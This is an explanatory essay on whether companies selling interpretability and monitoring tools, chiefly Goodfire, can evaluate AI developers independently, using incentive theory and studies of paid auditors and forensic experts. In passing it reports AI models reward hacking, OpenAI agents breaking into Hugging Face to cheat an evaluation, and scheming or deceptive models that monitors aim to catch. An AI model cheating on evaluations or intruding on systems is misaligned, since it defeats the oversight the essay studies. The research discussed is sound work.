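# Independence of AI safety research when interpretability tools are sold as products

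## Interpretability tools, the companies that sell them, and what independence means

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour using its internal computations as well as its outputs. A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, runs them through many layers of arithmetic and then produces the next word. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. Anyone can read the model's words, and whoever has its files can also inspect its activations, but nobody designed these for human readers and most of them look like noise. Interpretability tools are meant to extract usable information from them.

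For years, the people who built interpretability tools worked at universities, nonprofits and AI companies, and mostly published the tools or kept them in-house. Several organisations now sell them or related monitoring software, and some of these sellers also assess AI companies that are their customers, investors or possible buyers. Safety researchers want interpretability partly because a model can behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, and examining its internals might reveal the difference. If commercial ties make the people who examine models less careful, or less willing to report what they find, much of that value is lost.

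### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A law firm that uses a language model to find court cases might want a warning whenever the model makes something up. This is hard to detect from the text alone, because an invented citation looks just like a real one. The model's activations may be more informative, because recalling a case that appeared often in the training data could involve different computations from inventing a plausible one.

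A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity to detect a property such as whether an answer is invented. To build one, a researcher collects a few thousand questions with known answers, runs the model on them, saves the activations from one layer as it answers, and labels each answer as real or invented. The simplest probe then learns one weight for each number in the activation list. Its score is σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Someone picks a threshold, say 0.8, and the probe flags every answer that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more invented answers but also raises more false alarms. The probe needs little extra computation because the model has already computed h. It is harder to know what the probe has learned. If most of the invented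 answers in the training set concerned obscure cases, the probe may simply detect obscurity, and it will then miss a confident invention about a famous case. The only way to find out is to test it on new questions that include real answers about obscure cases and invented answers about famous ones. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes commercial work of this type on a related fault, reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by cheating on its task. The company presents its probes as efficient enough to monitor models in real time and at scale.

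A probe tests for one thing chosen in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder is meant to break a model's internal activity into many separate features that people can try to label. Researchers wanted such a tool because they had found that a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recounts the example of a well-known neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to separate those concepts. It expands each list of activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero at any moment, and then tries to rebuild the original list from the few that aren't. Training rewards an accurate rebuild and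 penalises the use of many features at once. People, or other AI models, then look at which inputs switch a feature on and give it a name. The law firm's supplier might find a feature that switches on at unfamiliar names and use it as the alarm. Both steps can go wrong, because the rebuild is only approximate and the name is somebody's guess.

Steering changes a model's features instead of reading them. The tool turns a feature up or down while the model is running, which changes the output. Goodfire's *Quickstart*, a guide for software developers, covers finding a feature, editing it and saving the altered model. Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors, described a demonstration in which users set features for celebrity to negative values. The model then called Brad Pitt "a very interesting character" and no longer gave his biography. In the law firm's case, an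 engineer might turn up a feature for uncertainty, hoping the model will admit it knows no such case. Testers can also use steering to provoke bad behaviour and see what lies behind a model's refusals. For sellers, steering makes it possible to offer a repair, which a customer with a faulty model wants more than a diagnosis.

### How the tools became products

Goodfire, a San Francisco company, is the clearest example of an interpretability laboratory whose business is selling tools. Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, who had worked together at a recruitment start-up, founded it in June 2024 with Tom McGrath, a co-founder of the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. They deliberately made it a for-profit company. According to Contrary Research, Ho had argued in December 2023 that for-profit organisations could grow far faster than a nonprofit and would bring new sources of money into safety work.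 That argument has some merit, because interpretability on large models needs a lot of computing power and scarce staff, and grants pay for only a limited amount of either.

Goodfire's founders chose to make it a public benefit corporation, and the company still described itself as one in a February 2026 press release carried by Venture Capital Access Online. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose, which directors must balance against shareholders' financial interest. This legal form protects directors who pass up revenue for the sake of the mission, but it does not require them to publish bad results.

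The first product was Ember, which Goodfire released in December 2024 and billed as the first hosted interpretability service of its kind. Customers sent text to Goodfire's servers and could read and edit the features of two open models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. In August 2025 it cost $0.35 per million tokens (fragments of words) for the small model and $1.90 for the large one. In a post titled *Announcing Open-Source SAEs...*, Goodfire also open-sourced the sparse autoencoders that powered the service, so outsiders could test them without being customers.

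Goodfire's later product, Silico, is broader. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on customers' own models, checks the models' internal health, traces failures and helps to improve performance. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* lists probes and sparse autoencoders among the agent's tools. By September 2026, the product menu on Goodfire's site listed versions of Silico for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision, but did not list Ember. The change brings the company closer to AI developers, because Silico's natural buyers are those training models now, whereas Ember let people study models that Meta had already released.

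The investors matter as much as the products. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, among the backers of its April 2025 funding round, and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in support. *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think*, by the lead investor, Menlo Ventures, describes this as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. It also says that Goodfire's earlier seed money came partly from the Anthology Fund, which Menlo runs with Anthropic. AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code Then Why Did Anthropic Invest* says Anthropic invested $1 million through that fund. Menlo was a party to the deal, so its account of how the investment was made is probably more reliable. If the $1 million figure is right, Anthropic supplied about 2% of the round,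 a real stake but hardly a controlling one.

In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, in a round led by the venture firm B Capital. Goodfire's announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, does not name Anthropic among the participants, though its list ends with "and others". It also describes monitors for models in use and a training method that Goodfire says halved one model's hallucination rate.

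In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive Sam Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer. OpenAI's staff were then trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. A companion piece, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, describes talks about "a possible acquisition or partnership". Nothing public establishes that OpenAI made a formal offer. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. That account is second-hand and leaves the motive open. If Goodfire did turn down the reported price, which was at least four times its last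 valuation, it may have been putting its mission first, or it may have expected to be worth more later. In the same month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would assess its models.

Within about two years, Goodfire had one leading AI developer as a shareholder and had discussed a sale to another, whose models it was also going to examine. The question of independence therefore applies to an existing arrangement, though none of this shows that anyone at Goodfire has slanted a result.

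### Other sellers, and tools nobody sells

Goodfire has smaller commercial rivals. Contrary Research listed several as of August 2025, including Tilde and Wisent. Tilde had raised $8 million and was moving towards infrastructure for training interpretability models. Wisent sold filters that read a model's internal state and change its behaviour. Two better-known safety organisations also have products, on different terms.

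Apollo Research is known for testing whether AI models scheme, or covertly work against their developers' intentions. It now also has a monitoring product called Watcher. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. In November 2026, the page on Apollo's website with this announcement also included an invitation to try Watcher. Apollo was also one of Ember's early partners, so an organisation that assesses AI developers has used another seller's tool. Such overlaps are common in this small field.

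Transluce is a nonprofit with US charitable status, and its website lists Docent, software for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, under "Products". It is also assessing OpenAI's work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither the organisation nor its staff will take payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. A nonprofit has no shareholders who would profit from a sale, which removes the largest potential financial reward, but Transluce still has a reputation to protect and a tool it would like people to use.

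AI companies also build interpretability tools for themselves, and sometimes publish the method. In 2026 Anthropic published a technique for finding directions in a model's middle layers that steer what it later writes, but had shown it only on its own closed models. *J-space, open models*, by an outsider, Elie, then reported related measurements on open models. It states that an AI model ran the experiments almost unaided and that the author is not an expert in the area, so its results should be treated with caution. Still, the episode suggests that outside checks on a published method are becoming easier. In-house researchers have no tool revenue to defend, but their employer owns the model they study and decides what they can publish.

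### Two questions about independence

Independence here means that researchers are free to choose methods, reach conclusions and publish them without control or reward from the party whose work they are checking. Either control or reward can exist without the other. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI decides how much Transluce's staff may see. A company with a wealthy customer might have full access and a contract that lets it publish anything, and still have a strong reason to keep the customer happy. A conflict of interest is a financial or personal stake that could sway a judgement, whether or not it does. Anthropic's shareholding in Goodfire would therefore give Goodfire a conflict of interest in any study of Claude, even if the study had no flaws.

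Whether selling a tool weakens independence is two questions, one about how rigorously the research is done and one about what gets published. On rigor, suppose the supplier of the made-up-citation probe tests it only on questions much like those in its training set, sets the threshold after seeing the results, and never compares it with the obvious, simpler alternative of asking the model whether it is sure. The published accuracy will look good but will be little evidence that the probe works. Selling the tool could make the research more or less rigorous. Goodfire argues that work with real customers gives it empirical feedback, and for invented citations this is plausible, since a lawyer who looks up the case soon learns whether the flag was right. The argument is much weaker for deception, because a customer whose monitor misses a deceptive model may never find out and will go on paying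 for it.

A supplier could run an excellent test, find that the probe fails on famous cases, and never publish the result. Outsiders can often spot poor rigor by reading a paper, but they can't see results that were withheld, so an organisation's published work is decent evidence of its rigor but poor evidence of its willingness to publish unfavourable results. In December 2024 Goodfire committed to regular safety audits and open communication about its safety measures, but it did not promise to publish adverse findings. It also removed features linked to harmful content from Ember and asked safety researchers who wanted to study them to apply for access. This is a sensible precaution against misuse, but it also lets the seller decide who examines the most safety-relevant part of the product.

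"Adverse finding" can also mean two things: that a model is unsafe, which hurts its developer, or that a seller's own tool does not work, which hurts the seller.

A seller's interest in reporting that a model is unsafe depends on whose model it is. Publication puts money at risk if the developer is a customer, an investor or a possible buyer, but otherwise it is close to free advertising. Goodfire's post on its reward-hacking probes opens with an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as part of an attempt to cheat on an evaluation. The incident was real and relevant, but a company that sells monitors gains when readers worry about unmonitored models, so its commercial interests can bias it towards alarm as well as silence. Some developers welcome bad news about their models. In September 2026, Ai2, a research institute that releases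 its models openly, published an account of how Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in those models to individual training examples.

A private customer, rather than the seller, mostly decides whether to publish what the tool finds. Goodfire's *Master Services Agreement* gives the customer ownership of whatever the tool outputs and requires each side to keep the other's confidential information secret for five years, or longer for trade secrets. If Silico revealed that a customer's model invents court cases, the customer would choose whether to tell the public, unless an individual order form changed these terms.

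A finding that an interpretability tool does not work is bad for its seller, whoever the customer is. The seller can never be independent on this question because it is checking itself. Customers could supply the missing reports, and Goodfire's agreement does not expressly ban publishing test results. But it limits customers to internal business use, and its confidentiality clause covers product information that isn't marked confidential, so a cautious lawyer might well advise customers to say nothing. The agreement also disclaims any warranty that results are accurate, which is ordinary for software but a little uncomfortable for a safety tool.

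Goodfire staff have at least once published findings that were awkward for the company's own methods. Cammarata, who works there, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the tangled neurons in the old image model, and that people can read neurons directly in models with ordinary design improvements. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, reports that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. If these findings are right, there is much less reason to build sparse autoencoders, which Ember ran on. Publishing them is to Goodfire's credit, but it is a mild test of independence, because a result that is bad for an old product can still be very good for the firm. Goodfire had already moved its sales to Silico, and according to The Information, Cammarata's work particularly interested Altman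 during the talks.

The two kinds of adverse finding are also hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose the law firm's probe runs for a month and raises no flags. Either the model has stopped inventing cases or the probe is failing to detect them, and the lack of flags alone doesn't show which. The developer would prefer the first explanation, and so would the seller, because the second means its product failed. When a customer and a seller prefer the same explanation, neither has much reason to pay for a test that would show which one is correct.

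## What economic theory predicts when a safety checker has customers

Economists studied versions of this problem long before anyone sold interpretability tools. Their models were mostly meant for teachers, builders and credit rating agencies, but they apply fairly well here. In two of the most relevant models, outcomes are bad even though every checker is honest.

### Effort follows pay

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with some reformers' proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to drill whatever the tests covered and neglect creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out when this would happen.

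In their model a worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer can measure the results of some tasks but not others. Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus on whatever the employer can measure. If time and attention are limited, a bonus on the measured task brings in more measured work but also pulls effort away from the rest. With two tasks, only one of them measurable, the best bonus rate is

B₁ − k·B₂,

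scaled down if the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk. B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work, and k is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces.

For example, the supplier of the made-up-citation probe does measured work when it raises accuracy on the law firm's trial questions. Its unmeasured work is searching for questions on which the probe fails, such as those that lead the model to invent a famous case. Suppose a unit of measured work is worth 3 to the firm and a unit of searching is worth 5. If each unit of measured work displaces 0.4 units of searching, the best bonus is 3 − (0.4 × 5) = 1, so paying for accuracy still does some good. If it displaces 0.8 units, the same calculation gives 3 − (0.8 × 5) = −1, so any bonus for accuracy does more harm than good and the firm should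 pay a flat fee.

Holmstrom and Milgrom used the same reasoning to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and commercial construction contracts normally include one. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, but homeowners can't easily measure attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, and the builder can switch effort freely between care and speed, the best contract has no bonus. This result assumes that people will do a fair amount of good work for a flat wage, which is probably truer of safety researchers than of most builders. But even a willing worker has a reason to shift effort toward a task that earns extra money.

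A company that sells tools can't count on a flat wage, because nearly all its income depends on what customers notice, such as speed, ease of use and whether a flagged bug was real. Customers are much less likely to notice that a control experiment is missing. So the model predicts that staff will spend more of their time on work that customers can judge, and that rigor will fall even if nobody is dishonest.

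The model also suggests a remedy, which is to put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, and to pay the two differently. Apollo Research did something like this when it left its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation (Apollo Research, 2026). It set up a separate product team, and philanthropic funders continued to pay for its governance work and some of its research. It also reserved a board seat for a "mission director", independent of the company and its funders, who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The split helps only if the researchers' pay and prospects don't depend on product sales, which is hard to arrange in a start-up where staff typically hold shares.

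### Picking the kindest checker

Suppose a flawed model has a 0.2 chance of passing any one evaluator's test. A developer that commissions one evaluation and always publishes it will get a false pass one time in five. If the developer instead commissions four and publishes only the best result, and the evaluators' errors are independent, the model fails all four with probability 0.8⁴, about 0.41. The developer then has a 0.59 chance of getting at least one pass to publish, even though no evaluator has lied or lowered its standards. If the developer had to publish all four results, the chance of four passes would be 0.2⁴, or one in 625.

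Readers who know about the selection can partly correct for it. Suppose half of all models are flawed, and a sound model passes any one test with probability 0.8 and a flawed model with probability 0.2. If the developer runs one evaluation and has to publish it, a model that passes has a 20% chance of being flawed. If the developer runs four and publishes only the best, the chance is 37%, because almost every sound model and most flawed ones pass at least once. A reader who doesn't know about the other three evaluations will still believe the chance is 20%.

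Economists call this ratings shopping. Skreta and Veldkamp modelled it in 2009, assuming that every credit rating agency issues an unbiased forecast and that the issuer, the firm selling the asset, chooses among them. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but inflated ratings had appeared only recently, which Skreta and Veldkamp attributed to assets becoming more complex. Forecasts vary more for a complex asset than for a simple bond, so the most favourable one is further from the truth. In the example above, the shopper's chance of a false pass rises from 19% to 87% if each evaluator passes a flawed model 40% of the time instead of 5%. Tests for deception are probably more like ratings of complex assets, since there is no agreed measure of deception inside a model to calibrate them against.

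A single seller can also shop for a good result by training four versions of a probe and reporting the best score. This will inflate the score less than choosing among different sellers' probes, because the four versions will tend to make the same mistakes.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) adds fees to the analysis. In its model, an agency posts a price, studies the investment and shows the issuer its proposed rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. No issuer pays to publish a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only on good ones. Some investors recognize this incentive, while "trusting" investors take ratings at face value. Trusting investors might be fund managers whose pay barely depends on how the investments turn out, or whose rules allow them to buy only highly rated assets.

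In this model, the market works less well with two rating agencies than with one under a broad range of conditions. A second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance at a favourable rating. Similarly, if AI developers can choose which results to publish, having more independent evaluators isn't obviously good, though people in AI safety usually treat it that way.

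Bolton and colleagues also examined an agreement between New York's attorney general and the three main rating agencies, under which issuers would pay upfront regardless of the rating. In the model, this removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still shop for a favorable one, so they would also require disclosure of every rating an issuer solicits. They warn that upfront fees may weaken an agency's reason to invest in accuracy, and suggest that someone may need to oversee its methods.

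### When honesty pays

Rating agencies usually defend themselves by saying that their reputation is worth more to them than any one fee. This is sometimes true, depending on how likely they are to be caught. Suppose an evaluator gains 5 by hiding an adverse finding, perhaps because a customer renews a contract, and would lose 40 in future business if the truth came out. Hiding the finding is profitable on average if the chance of exposure is below 5/40, or 0.125. The expected loss is 4 when the chance is 0.1, which is less than the gain, but rises to 8 when the chance is 0.2.

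In the model of Bolton and colleagues, a rating agency inflates its rating when the fee is larger than e·p·ρ, where e is the chance that its private bad signal is correct, p is the chance that a bad investment defaults, and ρ is the value of its reputation. The chance of exposure is e·p. Suppose an evaluator's bad results are right 80% of the time and a flawed AI model fails in public 25% of the time. The chance of exposure is then 0.2, so the evaluator does better by reporting honestly if its fee is less than 20% of the value of its reputation. If only half as many flawed models fail in public, that threshold drops to 10%. An evaluator whose fee is between 10% and 20% now does better by hiding bad results, although its skill and the value of its reputation haven't changed.

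Even this overstates the effect of reputation, because the model assumes that after a default investors can tell for certain whether the agency lied, an assumption the paper calls "somewhat extreme". When an AI model fails, someone would have to connect the failure with a test result that the evaluator never published. If that happened half the time, the original 0.2 would again fall to 0.1.

The other two numbers can change too. The gain from hiding grows with the size of the customer, and agencies in the model are more prone to inflate ratings for large or repeat issuers. There are only a few leading AI developers, so an evaluator that works for them almost inevitably has very large customers. The loss from exposure shrinks if the evaluator may run out of money next year, or if it is new to a kind of testing and has little reputation there to lose.

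Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, found that reputation disciplines a rating agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When complex products are a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough. A good reputation is then a poor guarantee of accurate ratings, because it makes inflated ones believable. They propose replacing payment by the issuer with a "platform-pays" model, which is similar to the pooled funding that people have proposed for AI evaluators.

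This result is partly good news for companies that sell tools. A firm with hundreds of ordinary customers who want fewer invented citations may be freer to report that its deception probe doesn't work than an evaluator that depends on contracts with three developers. This holds only if those customers bring in enough revenue to sustain the firm and wouldn't leave over bad news about the deception probe.

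Cole and Cooley are more optimistic about reputation. In *Rating Agencies*, they argue that it keeps ratings sound in equilibrium even when issuers pay for them. But they add that some distortion will always remain, because buyers don't have to reveal their ratings. So even if reputation protects rigor, adverse findings may not come out. Theory can't settle how large any of these effects are in practice, so that question needs experiments and audit data.

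### The case for selling safety tools

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, made the fullest case for going commercial in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), an essay paired with the announcement that Apollo was becoming a company. He is defending his own decision, though he lists more objections to it than many critics do. He defines an AGI safety product as one that makes a profit and meaningfully increases the safety of AI systems capable of automating safety research.

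His central claim is that people who build a tool that works on today's models will learn something useful about later ones, because he expects later systems to be scaled-up versions of current ones. Some commercial problems also resemble the safety problems he cares about. A company that wants to stop its coding agents from leaking private data needs a well-calibrated monitor, and the monitor's makers could adapt it to catch an agent that schemes. The commercial problem is far more common, so the makers can learn from many more failures. Apollo Research has since acted on this reasoning. Its *AI Agent Monitoring* describes Watcher as a product that checks each action of a coding agent before it runs and blocks the risky ones.

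Hobbhahn expected that an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. He thinks philanthropists should pay for some of this but that venture capital moves faster. He estimates that security makes up 5–10% of the IT market. If safety takes a similar share of the AI market, somebody will build very large companies to supply it. He would like those companies to belong to people who worry about extreme risks before they happen, and he doubts that founders who care only about profit would act in time.

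A forum essay from April 2026, *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, adds that philanthropic funding is unreliable. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in 2022 after granting about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months. Nonprofits also depend on a small number of grantmakers, who find results hard to measure and may hear about them only once a year. Customers are a harsher test because they stop paying if a tool doesn't help them, and its makers find out quickly.

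Grants also distort research, because researchers learn to work on what their funders like. But a grantmaker usually doesn't own the model being tested, so displeasing a grantmaker is a different kind of risk from displeasing the developer.

Like Goodfire's appeal to customer feedback, the essay's argument is weak for faults that customers never discover, and its own examples point to that limit. It describes AI companies that added safeguards after lawsuits, investigations or public scandal. xAI, for example, restricted its Grok image generator after California's attorney general began investigating sexualised deepfakes. The essay cites these cases as evidence that financial pressure works better than altruism. That may be true, but in each case the harm was visible and people could trace it to a product.

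### Whether safety companies drift

Critics of safety start-ups mostly worry about drift. A company begins with a safety mission, finds that a related product sells better, and moves towards it through a series of reasonable decisions. Hobbhahn calls this "getting pulled sideways" and gives examples. An organisation might sell safety evaluations to AI developers, find that the developers will pay more for capability tests or training environments, and end up making those instead. Another might build safety monitors that customers would rather use to analyse capabilities. A third might find too few AI developers to sustain it and turn to corporate customers whose problems have little to do with extreme risk.

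Hobbhahn also acknowledges the risk of motivated reasoning. For almost every decision that trades safety for profit, someone can argue that the profit will help safety in the long run, and sometimes they will be right. Multitask theory predicts the drift even without self-deception, but self-deception makes it harder to stop, because the people best placed to notice the drift have the most reason to explain it away. Hobbhahn concludes that safety products are a good idea only where the incentives really align. He would keep theoretical work and most governance work in nonprofits. He considers monitoring the most promising commercial area, but concedes that this had not yet been confirmed in practice.

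Critics usually cite OpenAI. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* recounts their argument that OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit committed to safety, created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and by 2024 had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. About half its safety researchers left that year. Defenders reply that such examples are few and that some companies have kept their safety commitments under pressure. One example, from the discussion under the essay, is Anthropic, which refused a US government demand to remove safeguards although a $200 million contract was at stake.

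The reply is fair but incomplete. Both companies develop frontier models, which cost far more than interpretability tools and bring much stronger pressure to grow, so neither is a close comparison for a company like Goodfire. But the shortage of examples is only slightly reassuring. Most sellers of safety tools are only a few years old, and if the theory is right, they would first drift by not running certain experiments, which outsiders would have no way to count.

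### A debugger or a certificate

The two sides disagree more about facts than about economics. Much depends on who pays. If the developer pays and also controls publication, it can shop for a favorable checker, and hiding bad news is rewarded. If buyers can't tell a good tool from a bad one, careful work earns nothing extra. Reputation is worth protecting only if failures become visible often enough. These conditions can differ between two sales of the same product.

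An engineer whose model keeps inventing court cases might buy an interpretability tool to fix it. She wants to hear about problems early. She wastes a day if the tool flags a fault that isn't there, and the law firm complains if it misses a real one, so she remembers both kinds of error. Because she pays for the tool, can judge it, and suffers when it fails, the client-pays arrangement does little harm here and probably makes the tool better.

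Now suppose the engineer's colleague in sales needs a document showing that the same model is safe, because the law firm won't sign without one. The deal closes once the model passes, so an adverse finding delays it. If the model passes when it shouldn't, the law firm and its clients suffer most of the harm, perhaps much later.

Suppose two sellers compete for both buyers. One seller's tool passes a flawed model 20% of the time, and the other's passes it 60% of the time. The engineer will pay more for the strict tool because it finds more faults. If the model might be flawed and the law firm can't tell the two certificates apart, the colleague will pay more for the lenient tool, so a seller in that market makes more money by finding fewer faults.

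Selling debuggers is only a partial answer, because the engineer rewards the seller only for catching faults that she will eventually notice, and she has no particular reason to publish them. Sellers of certificates have some reason to be strict, because a certificate from a notoriously lenient checker is worth little to a reader who can tell lenient checkers from strict ones. That incentive is weaker when the readers are like the trusting investors, who need to have a certificate on file and lose little if it is wrong.

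One company on Hobbhahn's list of safety product makers sets standards for AI risks and also insures against them. An insurer that must pay when a model fails wants strict tests, even if it never debugs models itself. But it learns mostly from claims, so a deceptive model that has not yet cost anyone money would look safe to insure.

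## Experiments and statistical studies of checkers paid by those they check

Measuring how much checkers favour whoever pays them is difficult because researchers have to find the right answer without relying on the checker. They have done this well for emissions from factory chimneys and less well for bonds, drugs and company accounts. It is harder still for claims about what happens inside a language model, which limits how far these results apply to such claims.

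### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The plants choose and pay the auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment in which they and the state regulator changed this arrangement for some plants and kept it for others.

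Under the old system, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor caught filing false figures could lose its certificate. But the regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it hardly used them, and the prices suggested that many auditors weren't doing the work. Plants under the old system that reported paying anything paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000.

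The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly moved about half of them to a reformed system, in which they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without notice, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

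Near the end of the second year, the same engineers made surprise visits to plants still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% in the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. If the plants had simply been adjusting their equipment to barely meet the limit, the engineers' readings would have bunched below it too.

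The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come from better firms signing up. Some misreporting remained, as auditors still put 39% of reformed plants just below the limit for particles, while the engineers put 14% there.

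About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants with reformed audits was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Nearly all of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator treated violations. It rarely closed a plant or cut off its electricity for a small violation, but it did so or threatened to in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Honest reports changed behaviour where someone was likely to act on them. This matters for proposals to improve evaluations of AI models that don't say what should follow a bad result.

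The experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment, a higher fixed fee and repeat checks each contributed, because the researchers introduced them as one package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant can bribe even a well-paid auditor if nobody checks the readings, and auditors known for leniency still win business if plants choose their auditors, whatever the checks find. There is weaker evidence on two of the parts. The accuracy bonus came a year after the rest, and the pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations just as it began, but nobody randomised the timing. Auditors also seem to have become more accurate at old-system plants soon after the engineers visited one of their clients.

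The Gujarat experiment tested pooled funding together with repeat checks, so it isn't direct evidence for pooling AI evaluators' funding without such checks.

The repeat checks are also the hardest part to copy. They worked because a second engineer could take the same measurement at the same chimney. A law firm that bought the made-up-citation probe could do something similar by looking up the cases cited in a random fifth of the model's answers. A second team could rerun a deception probe and get the same score, but this would confirm the arithmetic, not that the score measures deception. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which the employer randomly changes something and sees whether the agent reports the change. For interpretability, the commissioning body could give an evaluator a model with a planted fault that only that body knows about. That would expose a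 lazy or timid evaluator, although a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose in training.

### Experts who know which side hired them

Gujarat's auditors often made up numbers. Most interpretability researchers would never do that, so a more relevant worry is how far a client can sway someone who is trying to be accurate. The psychologist Daniel Murrie and his colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same sex offenders from the same case files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

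The study put only mild pressure on the experts, though its deception was elaborate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* says the experts received two days of real training on two standard risk scales and, a few weeks later, met a supposed attorney who made slightly slanted remarks and hinted at more paid work. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the meeting lasted 15 minutes and the experts earned $100 per file. Only four experts guessed that the case was a sham.

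Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that large puts the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts. On the more subjective of the two scales, a checklist for psychopathy, the average gap was about three points. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if they were opponents at a trial. Pacific Standard reports that the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs, while ordinary error would produce that result in fewer than 3%. When Murrie's team later showed the experts their scores, most thought that some other type of expert was vulnerable to bias, with public employees suspecting private practitioners and older experts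 suspecting younger ones.

Random allocation matters here because lawyers in real trials look for experts who already agree with them. Field studies can show that experts are partial but can't explain why, as *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out. *Do PCL-R Scores from State or Defense Experts Best Predict Future Misconduct* (Boccaccini, Turner and colleagues, 2012) cites an earlier study of real proceedings in which state and defence experts' scores on the psychopathy checklist differed by more than 0.83 standard deviations. Murrie's experiment produced a gap of about that size without lawyers choosing the experts. The experiment can't show which side's experts were further from the truth, though, because it compared the two sides only with each other.

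Later experiments have given mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 German psychologists and psychology students to judge whether a child's allegation of abuse was credible. Overall ratings did not differ significantly between participants working for the defence, for the lawyers on the accuser's side and for the court. But those working for the defence put more weight on evidence that undermined the allegation than those on the accuser's side did. Otzipka and Volbert also describe one earlier team that produced the bias with a letter from the hiring party and another that tried the same method without success. Their own participants read a summary online for a voucher worth €5 or €7, with no attorney to meet and no prospect of further work, so they may well have felt less loyalty to their side. The study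 also recruited fewer people than planned, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

The German result suggests a subtler way for a client to influence an interpretability report. Two assessors might agree on a model's overall risk but put different evidence in the summary, which is all most readers will see.

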